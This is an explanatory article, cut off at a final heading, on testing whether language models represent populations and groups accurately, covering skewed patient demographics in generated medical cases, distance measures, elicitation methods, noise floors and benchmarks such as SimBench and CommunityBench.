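# Testing how language models represent and affect groups, and why tests of single answers are not enough

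## What population-level tests measure

Language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on a very large body of earlier text. People use them to answer questions, write teaching material, screen job applications and stand in for survey respondents. Developers usually judge a model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and report the average score, which describes the typical answer. Population-level tests instead measure properties of the whole set of answers, such as whether the patients in a model's medical examples resemble real patients, or whether the opinions it attributes to a country's citizens vary as much as the citizens' own opinions do.

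In a simple example from medical teaching, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, write short patient cases for 15 diseases of the heart and blood vessels (*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*). They ran each of ten wordings of the request 100 times, which gave 1,000 cases per disease from each model, and compared the share of men with US health data. Of GPT-4o's 1,000 heart-attack patients, 927 were men, while the real share is about 61%. Of GPT-4's 1,000 heart-failure patients, 901 were men, while the real share is about half. A teacher reading any one of these cases would have no reason to object to the patient's sex, since plenty of men have heart attacks, and could find the fault only by counting men and women across many cases. A student who worked through GPT-4o's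 whole set of heart-attack cases would meet about one woman for every thirteen men, compared with roughly two women for every three men in reality. The study did not test how such cases affect students.

Newer models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer made similar errors. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 36,000 cases across 18 conditions from two such models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The share of women or men was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. The share of at least one racial group was off by that much in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study of GPT-4 had found errors this large in 12 of 18 conditions on both measures, though Docking and colleagues used the published figure and did not rerun GPT-4.

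One suggested explanation is that a model may write the prototypical patient where a representative sample is wanted. That is a fair way to read a request for one case. But if 61% of patients are men, "man" is the best single guess every time, and a model that always makes the best guess produces a set with no women in it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in Krieger and colleagues' data men made up 88% of GPT-4's patients with high blood pressure and only about 49% of the real ones, so there was no male majority to exaggerate. All four models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the shares for current models may differ.

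### The two kinds of test

An individual-level test scores one answer, one simulated person or one decision at a time and averages the scores. The result of a population-level test depends on a whole set of answers, people, decisions or models taken together. Even a benchmark of a million questions is an individual-level test if it scores each answer independently of the others.

Krieger and colleagues' second experiment shows how the same answers can be used in an individual-level or a population-level test. They took 50 real patient notes, made a male and a female version of each, and had GPT-4o list likely diagnoses 100 times per version. Averaging the accuracy of all 10,000 lists would be an individual-level test. Krieger and colleagues instead compared the two versions of each note and found that accuracy differed significantly for 11 of the 50. It was lower for the female version in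 eight of these and for the male version in three. A model's average accuracy could rise considerably without changing that split. Most of the differences were small, and the notes came from a single database.

Population-level tests measure a model's ability to represent the range of views in a group, treat different groups evenly, and avoid effects that are harmful only in aggregate. A group is a set of people who share stated characteristics, such as country, age and education. This ability is relevant to alignment, which in AI research means making a system act in accordance with human intentions and values. Evidence that models fall short in representing the range of views has been accumulating for some years. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes two patterns in that literature. Models flatten the views of smaller countries and subgroups, and they misrepresent groups inconsistently,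 favouring different people depending on the model and the topic. The inconsistency is harder for testers to deal with, because a correction developed for one model or topic may not work for another.

### Why an average leaves the question open

An individual-level test averages the scores on all items. This average stays the same however the failures are arranged among the items, so it can't measure spread, group differences, joint failures or worst cases, which all depend on that arrangement.

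Suppose a model makes one decision about each of 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority, and gets 50 decisions wrong. Its accuracy is 95% whether the errors are spread evenly and affect five members of the minority, or all fall on the minority and affect 50. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, they studied five families of models on 19 benchmarks and found that overall scores often hid uneven performance across subject areas. On the uneven benchmarks, the overall score shifted substantially when they reduced the share of overrepresented areas.

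Population-level tests can also measure whether models fail the same people. Two screening models that each wrongly reject 10% of applicants may reject the same applicants or entirely different ones. Severity matters too, since a set of slightly unpleasant answers can have the same mean score as a set of mostly harmless answers with a few dreadful ones. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm in model output, therefore uses statistics that give weight to the worst outcomes. Some effects appear only when models interact. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports biases that emerge this way and change with the number of models taking part.

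Two models can score almost equally well on individual answers while one predicts the population share much worse, even when no minority or rare disaster is involved. Suppose everyone in a population has a 50% chance of answering "yes" to a question. Model A predicts 50% for each person and model B predicts 55%. A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Lower is better. Model A is off by 0.5 every time, so it scores 0.2500. Model B is off by 0.45 when the answer is "yes" and by 0.55 when it is "no", so it scores the average of 0.2025 and 0.3025, which is 0.2525. Yet A gets the population share exactly right, while B misses it by five percentage points, which would be a serious error in an election poll.

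This follows from the formula for the expected Brier score, which is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)² when the true probability is *p* and the prediction is *q*. The first term comes from the unpredictability of individuals, and no model can remove it. The second is the square of the model's error, so an error of five percentage points adds only 0.0025, or one per cent of the score. Separating A from B by their Brier scores at the usual standard (a difference of two standard errors) would take about 1,600 respondents.

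In this example, the Brier score still ranks A first, by a small margin. The score is lowest when every person's probability is right, and a model that good would also get every share right. But real models are imperfect, and among imperfect models the order can flip. Suppose half the population has a 20% chance of "yes" and the other half an 80% chance, so that the true share is again 50%.

| True chance of "yes" | Model and its predictions | Brier score | Error on the overall share |
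|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | A: 50% for everyone | 0.2500 | 0 points |
| 50% for everyone | B: 55% for everyone | 0.2525 | 5 points |
| 20% for one half, 80% for the other | C: 50% for everyone | 0.2500 | 0 points |
| 20% for one half, 80% for the other | D: 25% and 85% | 0.1625 | 5 points |

Model D predicts individual people far better than Model C does. It also predicts each half better, with an error of five points compared with thirty for C. Model C predicts the overall share better, because its two large errors are in opposite directions and cancel. The Brier score can't determine which model is better, because that depends on what the model is used for.

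The general point is older than language models. In *Difficulty of selecting among multilevel models using predictive accuracy* (2015), Wei Wang and the statistician Andrew Gelman compared models fitted to 71 different answers from a US election survey. One model ignored which state a respondent lived in, one treated each state separately, and one, a compromise between the two, pulled the estimates for states with few respondents towards the overall pattern. The compromise was plainly the most sensible and predicted held-out respondents best, but it hardly beat the model that ignored states. Gelman also described this result in a blog post, *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance* (2015).

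Gelman explains this with a single group in which the true share is 40%. He uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An estimate of 41% has an expected loss of 0.6732, while estimates of 38% and 44% have losses of 0.6739 and 0.6763 (the post swaps these two figures). A perfect estimate would have a loss of 0.6730. Improving the estimate from 38% or 44% to 41% therefore reduces the loss by only 0.0006 to 0.003 per respondent, which is nearly impossible to detect in a survey of normal size. But 38%, 41% and 44% were Mitt Romney's shares of the two-party vote in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon in 2012, and political scientists would not treat those three states as alike.

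A reader of the post objected that this counts against log loss but not against predictive accuracy itself. Gelman had no general answer, but said that in this example it made sense to compare predictions for states rather than for voters. This rightly concedes much of the objection, because the fault is in scoring predictions voter by voter, and scoring them by state is still a test of predictions.

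Wang and Gelman had measured error respondent by respondent. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow*, asked what happens when the predictions are then added up. The method in their title is a standard way to get population figures from an unrepresentative sample. The analyst fits a model to the sample, predicts the answer for every cell (the smallest group in the study, say women under 30 with a degree in one state), and weights each prediction by the number of such people in the population:

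θ = Σ *N*ⱼθⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ

Here θⱼ is the prediction for cell *j* and *N*ⱼ is the number of people in it. Kuh and colleagues simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people, so that they knew the true figures, and fitted competing models to skewed samples from each. They ranked the models by how well each predicted individual respondents left out of the fitting, and again by how well each estimated the population figure. The two rankings differed. They still differed when the respondents were weighted to resemble the population, which suggests that the skewed sample was not the main cause. Kuh and colleagues attribute the difference to aggregation, in which individual errors average out. The individual-level score correctly identified the best and worst models but got the order wrong in between. For estimates about smaller areas, the best model varied by area.

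Population-level error is often hard to measure directly, mostly because a survey records each respondent's answer but the population's true average is unknown. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on the same blog, discusses a proposal by Kennedy and colleagues to use the sample's own average in each cell as a substitute. This requires several respondents in every cell, which is difficult when cells are narrowly defined, but broader cells may hide a bias in who answered. A reader of that post doubted whether a sample of unknown bias can substitute for the true average at all. Tests of language models have the same problem because they also need reference data on real people.

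### Three standards for a model

A population-level test also needs a standard for what the set of answers should look like. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses them to categorise the field. For example, 60% of a city's residents might want to ban cars from the centre, while 30% want no ban and 10% want one only at weekends.

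Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as the population does. Over 1,000 runs it should favour the full ban about 600 times, oppose it 300 times and suggest weekends 100 times. This standard suits a model that stands in for people, as when a researcher pilots a survey or simulates a town. Sorensen and colleagues advise testers to compare whole distributions and not just average responses, and several distance measures can be used to do this. However, a model that meets the standard will often repeat harmful opinions if they are popular. Testers also have to choose a population, which is easy for a survey of Dutch adults, but it is not clear that there is a right choice for a general chatbot with users everywhere.

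Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model meets this standard if its response covers every reasonable answer, so each of the 1,000 responses would set out all three positions. The standard suits advice and questions on which thoughtful people differ. A model that met it perfectly would fail a distributional test, because its 1,000 responses would be nearly identical. It is hard to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many produces false balance, where a fringe view gets as much room as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model state how much support each view has, though they add that models of the time were poor at this.

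Steerable pluralism requires a model to take up a chosen perspective faithfully on request, for example to answer as the residents who oppose any ban would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* includes personalization and adaptation to particular cultures in this category. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the standard to models that must follow an employer's own decision policy. In one of the study's domains, models with very different scores for following the policy's reasoning reached similar accuracy in their final decisions, so a test of decisions alone would have missed the difference. Steering by broad labels also risks stereotyping, since a prompt such as "answer as an older rural voter" can lead a model to treat a varied group as if its members were all alike.

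None of the three fits a question with an established answer. Suppose that 30% of adults believe that antibiotics kill viruses. A model that matched public opinion would tell 30% of the people who asked that they do, and a model that covered all existing views would present the error as one side of a debate. Accuracy is the right standard for such questions, and an individual-level test measures it well. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones, which have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or are accepted by large parts of the population. Their definition of "correct" is a little loose because it includes both what can be verified and whatever an overwhelming majority believes, even though such majorities have sometimes been wrong.

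The right standard for the same fact can change with the task. If a health agency wants to know how many people hold the false belief about antibiotics, a model that simulates the public should reproduce the 30%. The set of heart-attack cases also has to match a distribution, but it is the distribution of patients in medical records rather than of public opinion.

### What current benchmarks cover

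In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited eleven commonly used alignment benchmarks, then extended the audit to 16. They distinguish four levels of evidence: what the model learned in training, how it responds to fixed inputs, how it behaves over a conversation, and how a whole system behaves in use, with its users, rules and oversight. Two trained coders, neither of them an author, scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions, such as whether it measures how a model handles an unclear request or keeps track of earlier turns. The coders' agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

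Most of the evidence came from single responses. Four of the 16 benchmarks tested conversation, each covering a different part of it. There was least evidence about systems in use, and only τ-bench received full credit for a realistic workflow. No benchmark measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, and only τ-bench received even partial credit for measuring whether the user can steer how the system reaches one. This gap matters in practice because the same model can behave quite differently in two products. In a further test with 180 transcripts, an instruction to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on that dimension from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33.

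Critics could say that the rubric comes from human–computer interaction research, so the audit finds the gaps that field expects. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another rubric would give different results. A more important limit here is that all eight dimensions concern one user and one system. None covers the spread of answers across people, gaps between groups, or failures that several models share. The audit therefore supports the principle that evidence must be at the same level as the claim, but it doesn't count how many benchmarks test populations.

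A larger review comes closer to that count. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. The main or only result in 166 of them was the proportion of items passed or failed, which is an average of separate scores, and only 36 distinguished degrees of harm. Most (170) tested only for risks their makers had specified in advance. Yu and colleagues classed only two as able to reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. One of them, LLMArena, puts several models in the same environment, where herding can appear.

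## Comparing a model's answers with a population's

A model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce their response distribution, the share of the group that chose each option of a question. Distributional fidelity is how closely the model's response distribution matches the group's. To measure it, testers choose a survey and some groups within it, then weight the respondents to resemble the population. They describe a group to the model, obtain a response distribution from it, and compute the distance between that distribution and the human one. They then compare this distance with that of a trivial guess.

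Two papers from 2023 shaped this procedure. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues used language models to simulate samples of human respondents and reported promising results. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with those of US survey respondents. They took their questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and the resulting test set, OpinionQA, is still widely used.

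### The survey and its weights

The procedure needs closed questions, because free-text answers have no fixed options to count. It also works best when groups disagree on the questions, since a test that all groups answer alike can't show whether a model distinguishes between them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used 100 questions from a set of 500 contentious ones in OpinionQA, with answers from six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White respondents. Selecting contentious questions makes a test harder than an ordinary survey, so scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

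People who answer a survey rarely resemble the population exactly. Survey organisations therefore give each respondent a weight, which is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If people under 30 make up 20% of a country but only 10% of a sample, each of them gets a weight of 2 and each older respondent gets 80/90, or about 0.89. If 70% of the under-30s and 40% of the others say "yes", the raw figure is 43% and the weighted figure is 46%. A tester who used the raw figure would mark down a model that matched the population exactly.

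Weights correct only for characteristics that the survey recorded. They don't help if the young people who answer surveys think differently from the young people who don't. In some tests, they also make little difference. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated answers to two large surveys with real ones. Reweighting the groups to their population shares left the distance between the models' answers and people's almost unchanged.

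### Two measures of distance

Total variation distance adds up the differences between two distributions and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*, and *q*ᵢ is that option's share in the model's distribution. The result, between 0 and 1, is the smallest share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the distributions to match. The sum is halved because each changed answer affects two options and would otherwise count twice.

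Total variation ignores the order of the options. Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, takes the order into account. It treats the distributions as two piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move and how far. For *N* ordered options, the normalized version is

EMD = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ| / (*N* − 1)

where *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the shares of people and of model answers on options 1 to *k*, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. Dividing by *N* − 1, the length of the scale, keeps the result between 0 and 1. A distance of 1 means that everyone would have to move from one end of the scale to the other.

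Suppose that a survey asks people whether they are satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied with their local hospital, and two models predict the result.

| | Satisfied | Neutral | Dissatisfied | Total variation | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Model X | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model Y | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each model puts 20% of the respondents on the wrong option, so total variation is 0.2 for both. But Model X moves them one step, or half the length of the scale, from neutral to satisfied, while Model Y moves them the full length, from satisfied to dissatisfied. Model Y's earth mover's distance is therefore twice as large, and a hospital manager would probably mind its error more.

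Earth mover's distance makes no sense for options without an order, such as political parties, and it assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size. An option such as "refused to answer" has no place on the scale. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a framework for checking simulated respondents, therefore uses total variation for categories and a normalized earth mover's distance for numerical answers. Some other studies use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Like total variation, it ignores order and is 0 for a perfect match.

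### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

A person gives one answer to a survey question, but the test requires a distribution of answers from the model. There are three main ways to obtain this distribution, called elicitation methods.

- **Token probabilities.** A model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the options have letters, the tester can read off the probability of each letter.
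- **Repeated sampling.** The tester asks for a single answer many times and counts the results. In a variant, the model writes out a long sequence of answers in one go.
- **Stated percentages.** The tester asks the model to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option.

These methods can give very different results even when the prompt states the right distribution. Meister and colleagues told models the chance that a biased coin would land on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were often far from that chance, while stated percentages and written sequences of 30 flips came much closer.

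The same happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues averaged total variation over three datasets: OpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, and a new set of ratings of how likely people were to read particular books. These were their results for GPT-4:

| Elicitation method | GPT-4's total variation |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled to spread them out | 0.273 |
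| Written sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| *Uniform guess, for comparison* | *0.363* |

The same model did much worse or clearly better than a guess that gives every option the same share, depending on the method. The token probabilities did badly mainly because they were concentrated on one or two options. Rescaling solved most of that problem for GPT-4 but hardly helped Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, whose distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. Earlier studies, including one by Santurkar and colleagues, had relied on token probabilities, so they probably underestimated how well their models could estimate public opinion.

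The models in that comparison are now old, but later work found a similar gap. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on three surveys. Its score is 1 minus the normalized earth mover's distance, expressed as a percentage. On this scale Model X would score 90 and Model Y 80, but even a uniform guess would score 75 in the hospital example. Averaged over the strongest model in each of five families, stated percentages scored 81.1, five repeated answers 64.0, and answers to five paraphrases of the question 66.4.

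Part of this gap comes from taking only five answers, since every share must then be a multiple of 20%. A model that sampled perfectly from the hospital survey would score about 86 on average with five answers. The observed scores are so much lower that the number of answers is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Kambhatla and colleagues then calibrated the distributions. Using questions with known human answers, they fitted a regression that estimated the share of people who chose an option from the share the model gave it. If a model tends to give 60% to options that only 40% of people choose, for example, the regression lowers such figures. On questions kept out of the fitting, average scores rose to 84.7 for repeated answers, 84.8 for paraphrases and 86.2 for stated percentages, which reduced the gap between methods from 17 points to less than two. Between one and ten human distributions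 could be enough to fit the correction. However, the correction made the results worse for some groups, and it needs some real survey data of the kind that the model is supposed to replace.

Describing the group to the model helped far less. Adding a line such as "Imagine you are…" with a demographic label raised the average score by about two points for paraphrases and one point for stated percentages, and made no difference for repeated answers. Meister and colleagues got better results by also showing the model how the group had answered five similar questions.

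In 2026, models still matched populations more closely when asked for percentages than when asked for single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured the match with Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is closer. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, asking for a distribution gave divergences of 0.011 to 0.023, while asking for single answers gave 0.056 to 0.090. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the figures were roughly 0.04 and 0.23 to 0.38.

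One objection to testing stated percentages is that estimating how Republicans would answer is a different ability from answering as one Republican after another. Meister and colleagues found that total variation was between 9% and 44% higher when models wrote out a sequence of answers than when they stated percentages. A good score for stated percentages is therefore weak evidence about a simulation in which the model plays each person separately. As a workaround, they suggest using an ordinary random number generator to draw individual answers from the model's stated percentages.

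Crowd workers also estimated the same distributions. Their average distance was 0.250 on the two datasets they saw, while GPT-4's was 0.204 when it stated percentages. Doing better than the workers is a weak standard, because people are known to be poor at guessing the views of their political opponents, and few researchers would accept a survey that asked people to guess what others think.

### Baselines and the noise floor

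A distance of 0.2 means little without a baseline, which is the score that a trivial predictor or random guessing would get.

The easiest baseline to beat is the uniform guess, which assigns each option in the hospital example a probability of one third. Its total variation distance from the survey is 0.267. Models X and Y are both somewhat closer, at 0.2.

The overall survey average is a harder baseline to beat. Suppose the hospital figures describe one group, older women, and the whole sample split 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13. Someone who knew nothing about older women and gave the overall figures would have a total variation of 0.05, a quarter of either model's error. Most groups resemble the whole population on most questions, so a model can easily beat the uniform guess without knowing anything specific about the group. Calculating the overall average requires survey data, which a tester already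 has but someone hoping to do without a survey does not.

The distance between two samples of real people shows how good a score could reasonably get. If researchers ran the same survey twice with different respondents, the two results would differ by chance. This difference is the noise floor, and a model that comes as close to the survey as a second survey would is about as good as the test can show. For two random samples of *n* people each, the expected total variation is roughly

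Σ √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (π*n*))

which for the hospital survey is about 0.70/√*n*. A model that knew the true population shares would do a little better, because only one of the two distributions would then contain chance error. Its expected distance is smaller by a factor of √2.

| People in the group | Expected distance between two samples | Expected distance of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
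| 300 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

With 1,000 people in the group, Models X and Y are well above the floor. With 17 people, a second survey would typically differ from the first by 0.17, so a model at 0.2 is hardly worse than a real survey. Groups that small are common when a tester combines characteristics, such as women under 30 without a degree in one region. Halving the floor takes four times as many respondents. Weighting raises the floor because some people count for more than others. The effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is each person's weight. With the weights in the example above, a sample of 1,000 is only as precise as an unweighted sample of 900.

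Few studies report this floor for their own surveys. Meister and colleagues come close, because they calculated that 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be an average of 0.115 away from it. Even a model that sampled perfectly would have about that much error when writing their sequences of 30 answers.

Experiments on people also set a floor on how closely a simulation can be shown to match them. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines an experiment in which five-person groups had to pool facts that only some members knew. With 70 groups in each condition, an AI facilitator increased the number of facts discussed by 2.9, with a standard error of 0.81. The smallest margin within which any independent simulation could be shown to match this effect is 1.645 × 0.81, or 1.33 facts. This margin is almost half the effect, and it comes from the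 uncertainty in the human experiment alone.

### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some datasets are opinion surveys, such as OpinionQA, Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey. Others contain moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes. All questions are in English and multiple choice.

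In the main part of the benchmark, which has 7,167 test cases, the model predicts the answers of everyone in a dataset. A second part has 6,343 cases about groups that share one characteristic, such as an age range or a religion. These cases come from five large surveys with at least 300 people in every group. Hu and colleagues left out combinations of characteristics because the groups would have been too small, which is the noise floor problem again. They applied survey weights where they could, but only eight of the 20 datasets use representative samples. For the others, the prompt describes the people who took part, for example as US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

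Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, and asked the others to state percentages. They turned total variation into a score:

*S* = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and a prediction worse than a uniform guess scores below 0. In the first version of the paper, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) divided the model's distance from people's answers by the uniform guess's distance on the same question. That fails when people split evenly, because the uniform guess's distance is then zero, so the later version divides by the uniform guess's average distance across the dataset.

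Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess.

Hu and colleagues add that a score of 40.8 places the model's predictions closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. This doesn't follow, because the score doesn't directly measure the model's distance from the uniform distribution. In the hospital example, Models X and Y would both score 25. Model Y is closer to uniform than to the survey (0.07 compared with 0.2), but Model X is much further from uniform (0.47) because it exaggerates the majority. The score measures how large an error is, but not whether the model made opinion too even or too one-sided.

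Performance varied widely between datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA but only 5.5 on choices between gambles. It scored 71 on three classic trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, but −38 on a larger set of moral dilemmas, possibly because the classic versions are famous and people's answers to them are widely discussed. The low score for gambles may partly reflect noise, since that dataset averages 17 answers per question. With that few answers, even a perfect model would typically miss by about 0.1 on an evenly split question.

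The top five models also all did worse than a uniform guess at predicting how funny people found jokes and how people answered a test of Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less likely to take on unpleasant views. They give conspiracy beliefs as another example, but all five models beat the uniform guess there, with scores between 16 and 33.

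Larger models generally did better. Reasoning before answering made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning. Scores correlated strongly (0.94) with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, although this comparison included only eight models.

#### Which groups models predict worst

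For the second part of the benchmark, Hu and colleagues compared each model's score for a group with its score for the whole population on the same question. All five leading models did worse for groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The loss depended heavily on how the group was defined:

| Characteristic that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
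| Political views or party | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These losses are probably larger than they would be on typical questions, because Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most. Smaller groups also have noisier human data, which would lower the scores slightly even if a model represented every group equally well. This noise could explain some of the loss for age or gender, but hardly a drop of ten points.

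#### Agreement and disagreement

Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, but Hu and colleagues use the term for post-training in general. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalized entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. The hospital survey has an entropy of 0.82, so tuning can stop helping even on a question with a 60% majority.

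The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94 for averages over many similar questions. The pattern was much weaker for single questions, where a regression that included the dataset, the model and the level of disagreement explained only 17% of the variation in distance.

Hu and colleagues explain the result by two opposing effects of tuning. Tuned models are better at following instructions, including the instruction to answer as a particular group. But they give less varied answers, since training on human preferences tends to concentrate a model on the answers that people rate most highly. To separate these effects, the researchers estimated how much tuning reduced the entropy of a model's predictions, and then how much entropy affected its score. The loss of variety lowered the score by 1.7 points on average, while everything else about tuning raised it by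 6.5, for a net gain of 4.7. Less varied answers do little harm on questions with broad agreement, so the benefit of tuning outweighs the harm there.

The effect of training is hard to isolate in this comparison, because the elicitation method changed too. The base models' scores come from token probabilities, and the tuned models' scores come from percentages given in their answers. When Hu and colleagues also read token probabilities from tuned models, the scores were far lower, often well below zero. Some of the 6.5 points may therefore come from the change of method. Using the best method for each model is still reasonable for someone choosing a simulator.

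Training on data from psychology experiments avoided some of the loss. Other researchers had trained Llama 3.1 70B this way to produce Centaur, which scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Unlike the instruction-tuned version, Centaur did better on questions with more disagreement. No model in the study had both this pattern and a overall score as high as the instruction-tuned version's.

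### Newer models

The newest models in SimBench's results date from spring 2025. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) provides more recent evidence. It presents Chiron, a model trained to predict people's behaviour. Chiron's developers compared it with four general models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 social science studies excluded from Chiron's training. The average error in the predicted response distributions, normalized to the answer scale, was 0.076 for Chiron and between 0.125 and 0.164 for the others.

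The three frontier models had larger errors than the fourth model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model without Chiron's special training. In one study, all three gave answers that did not vary within an experimental condition. More capable models simulated people more accurately in SimBench, but this result suggests that the link may not hold for the strongest current models. The result needs independent confirmation because it comes from the developers of a competing product. It also covers few experiments, and the scores are not comparable with SimBench's.

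### Communities instead of demographic groups

People of the same age and country can have little in common, so some researchers test models on groups that people have chosen to join. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses discussions from 6,919 Reddit communities. For each of 12,149 cases, the model receives a profile of the community, a post and about four real comments. It must either pick the comment that the community preferred or predict how the community's approval was divided among the comments. In two other tasks, the model writes a reply in the community's style and identifies a community from its preferences.

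The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred comment in 40% of cases, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Models did worse on small communities than on large ones. They did better when they saw the original conversations instead of a summary.

The results for predicted distributions show why baselines are necessary. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence of all the models, 0.113 (lower is better), but its ranking of the comments was almost unrelated to the community's, and its top choice was right in fewer than 10% of cases. A model that spread its shares almost evenly could produce this pattern. Lin and Wei's results table has no uniform baseline, but the average entropy allows a rough estimate of one. Approval in the benchmark is spread fairly evenly among the comments, so a uniform guess would score about 0.11 or better, as good as any of the models.

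The benchmark's human data are also less reliable than a survey's. Reddit publishes only the difference between each comment's upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the two numbers from the share of upvotes on the whole post. Voters are not a random sample of a community, and a comment can collect more votes simply because more people saw it. In the task of identifying communities, most models kept at least 85% of their usual accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the preference data and left only the text, which suggests that the models recognised the topic of the discussion and made little use of the community's preferences.

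## Checking whether differences between groups are right

Many surveys exist to compare groups. A sociologist may want to know whether unemployed people trust others less than employed people do, and a political party may want to know how its older and younger voters differ. A test that measures how far a model's answers are from each group's answers, and then averages those distances, doesn't check such comparisons. A model's answers can be fairly close to every group's and still show no differences between the groups, or show differences between the wrong groups.

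Suppose that 20% of group A, 50% of group B and 80% of group C say "yes" to a question, and that the groups are equally large. Three models predict their answers:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Model 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

All three models get the overall average exactly right, and their errors for the groups are similar in size. But Model 1 removes the differences, Model 2 exaggerates them, and Model 3 mixes up groups A and B. Someone who used Model 3 to find the group most opposed to a policy would pick the wrong one.

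### The Population Fidelity Score

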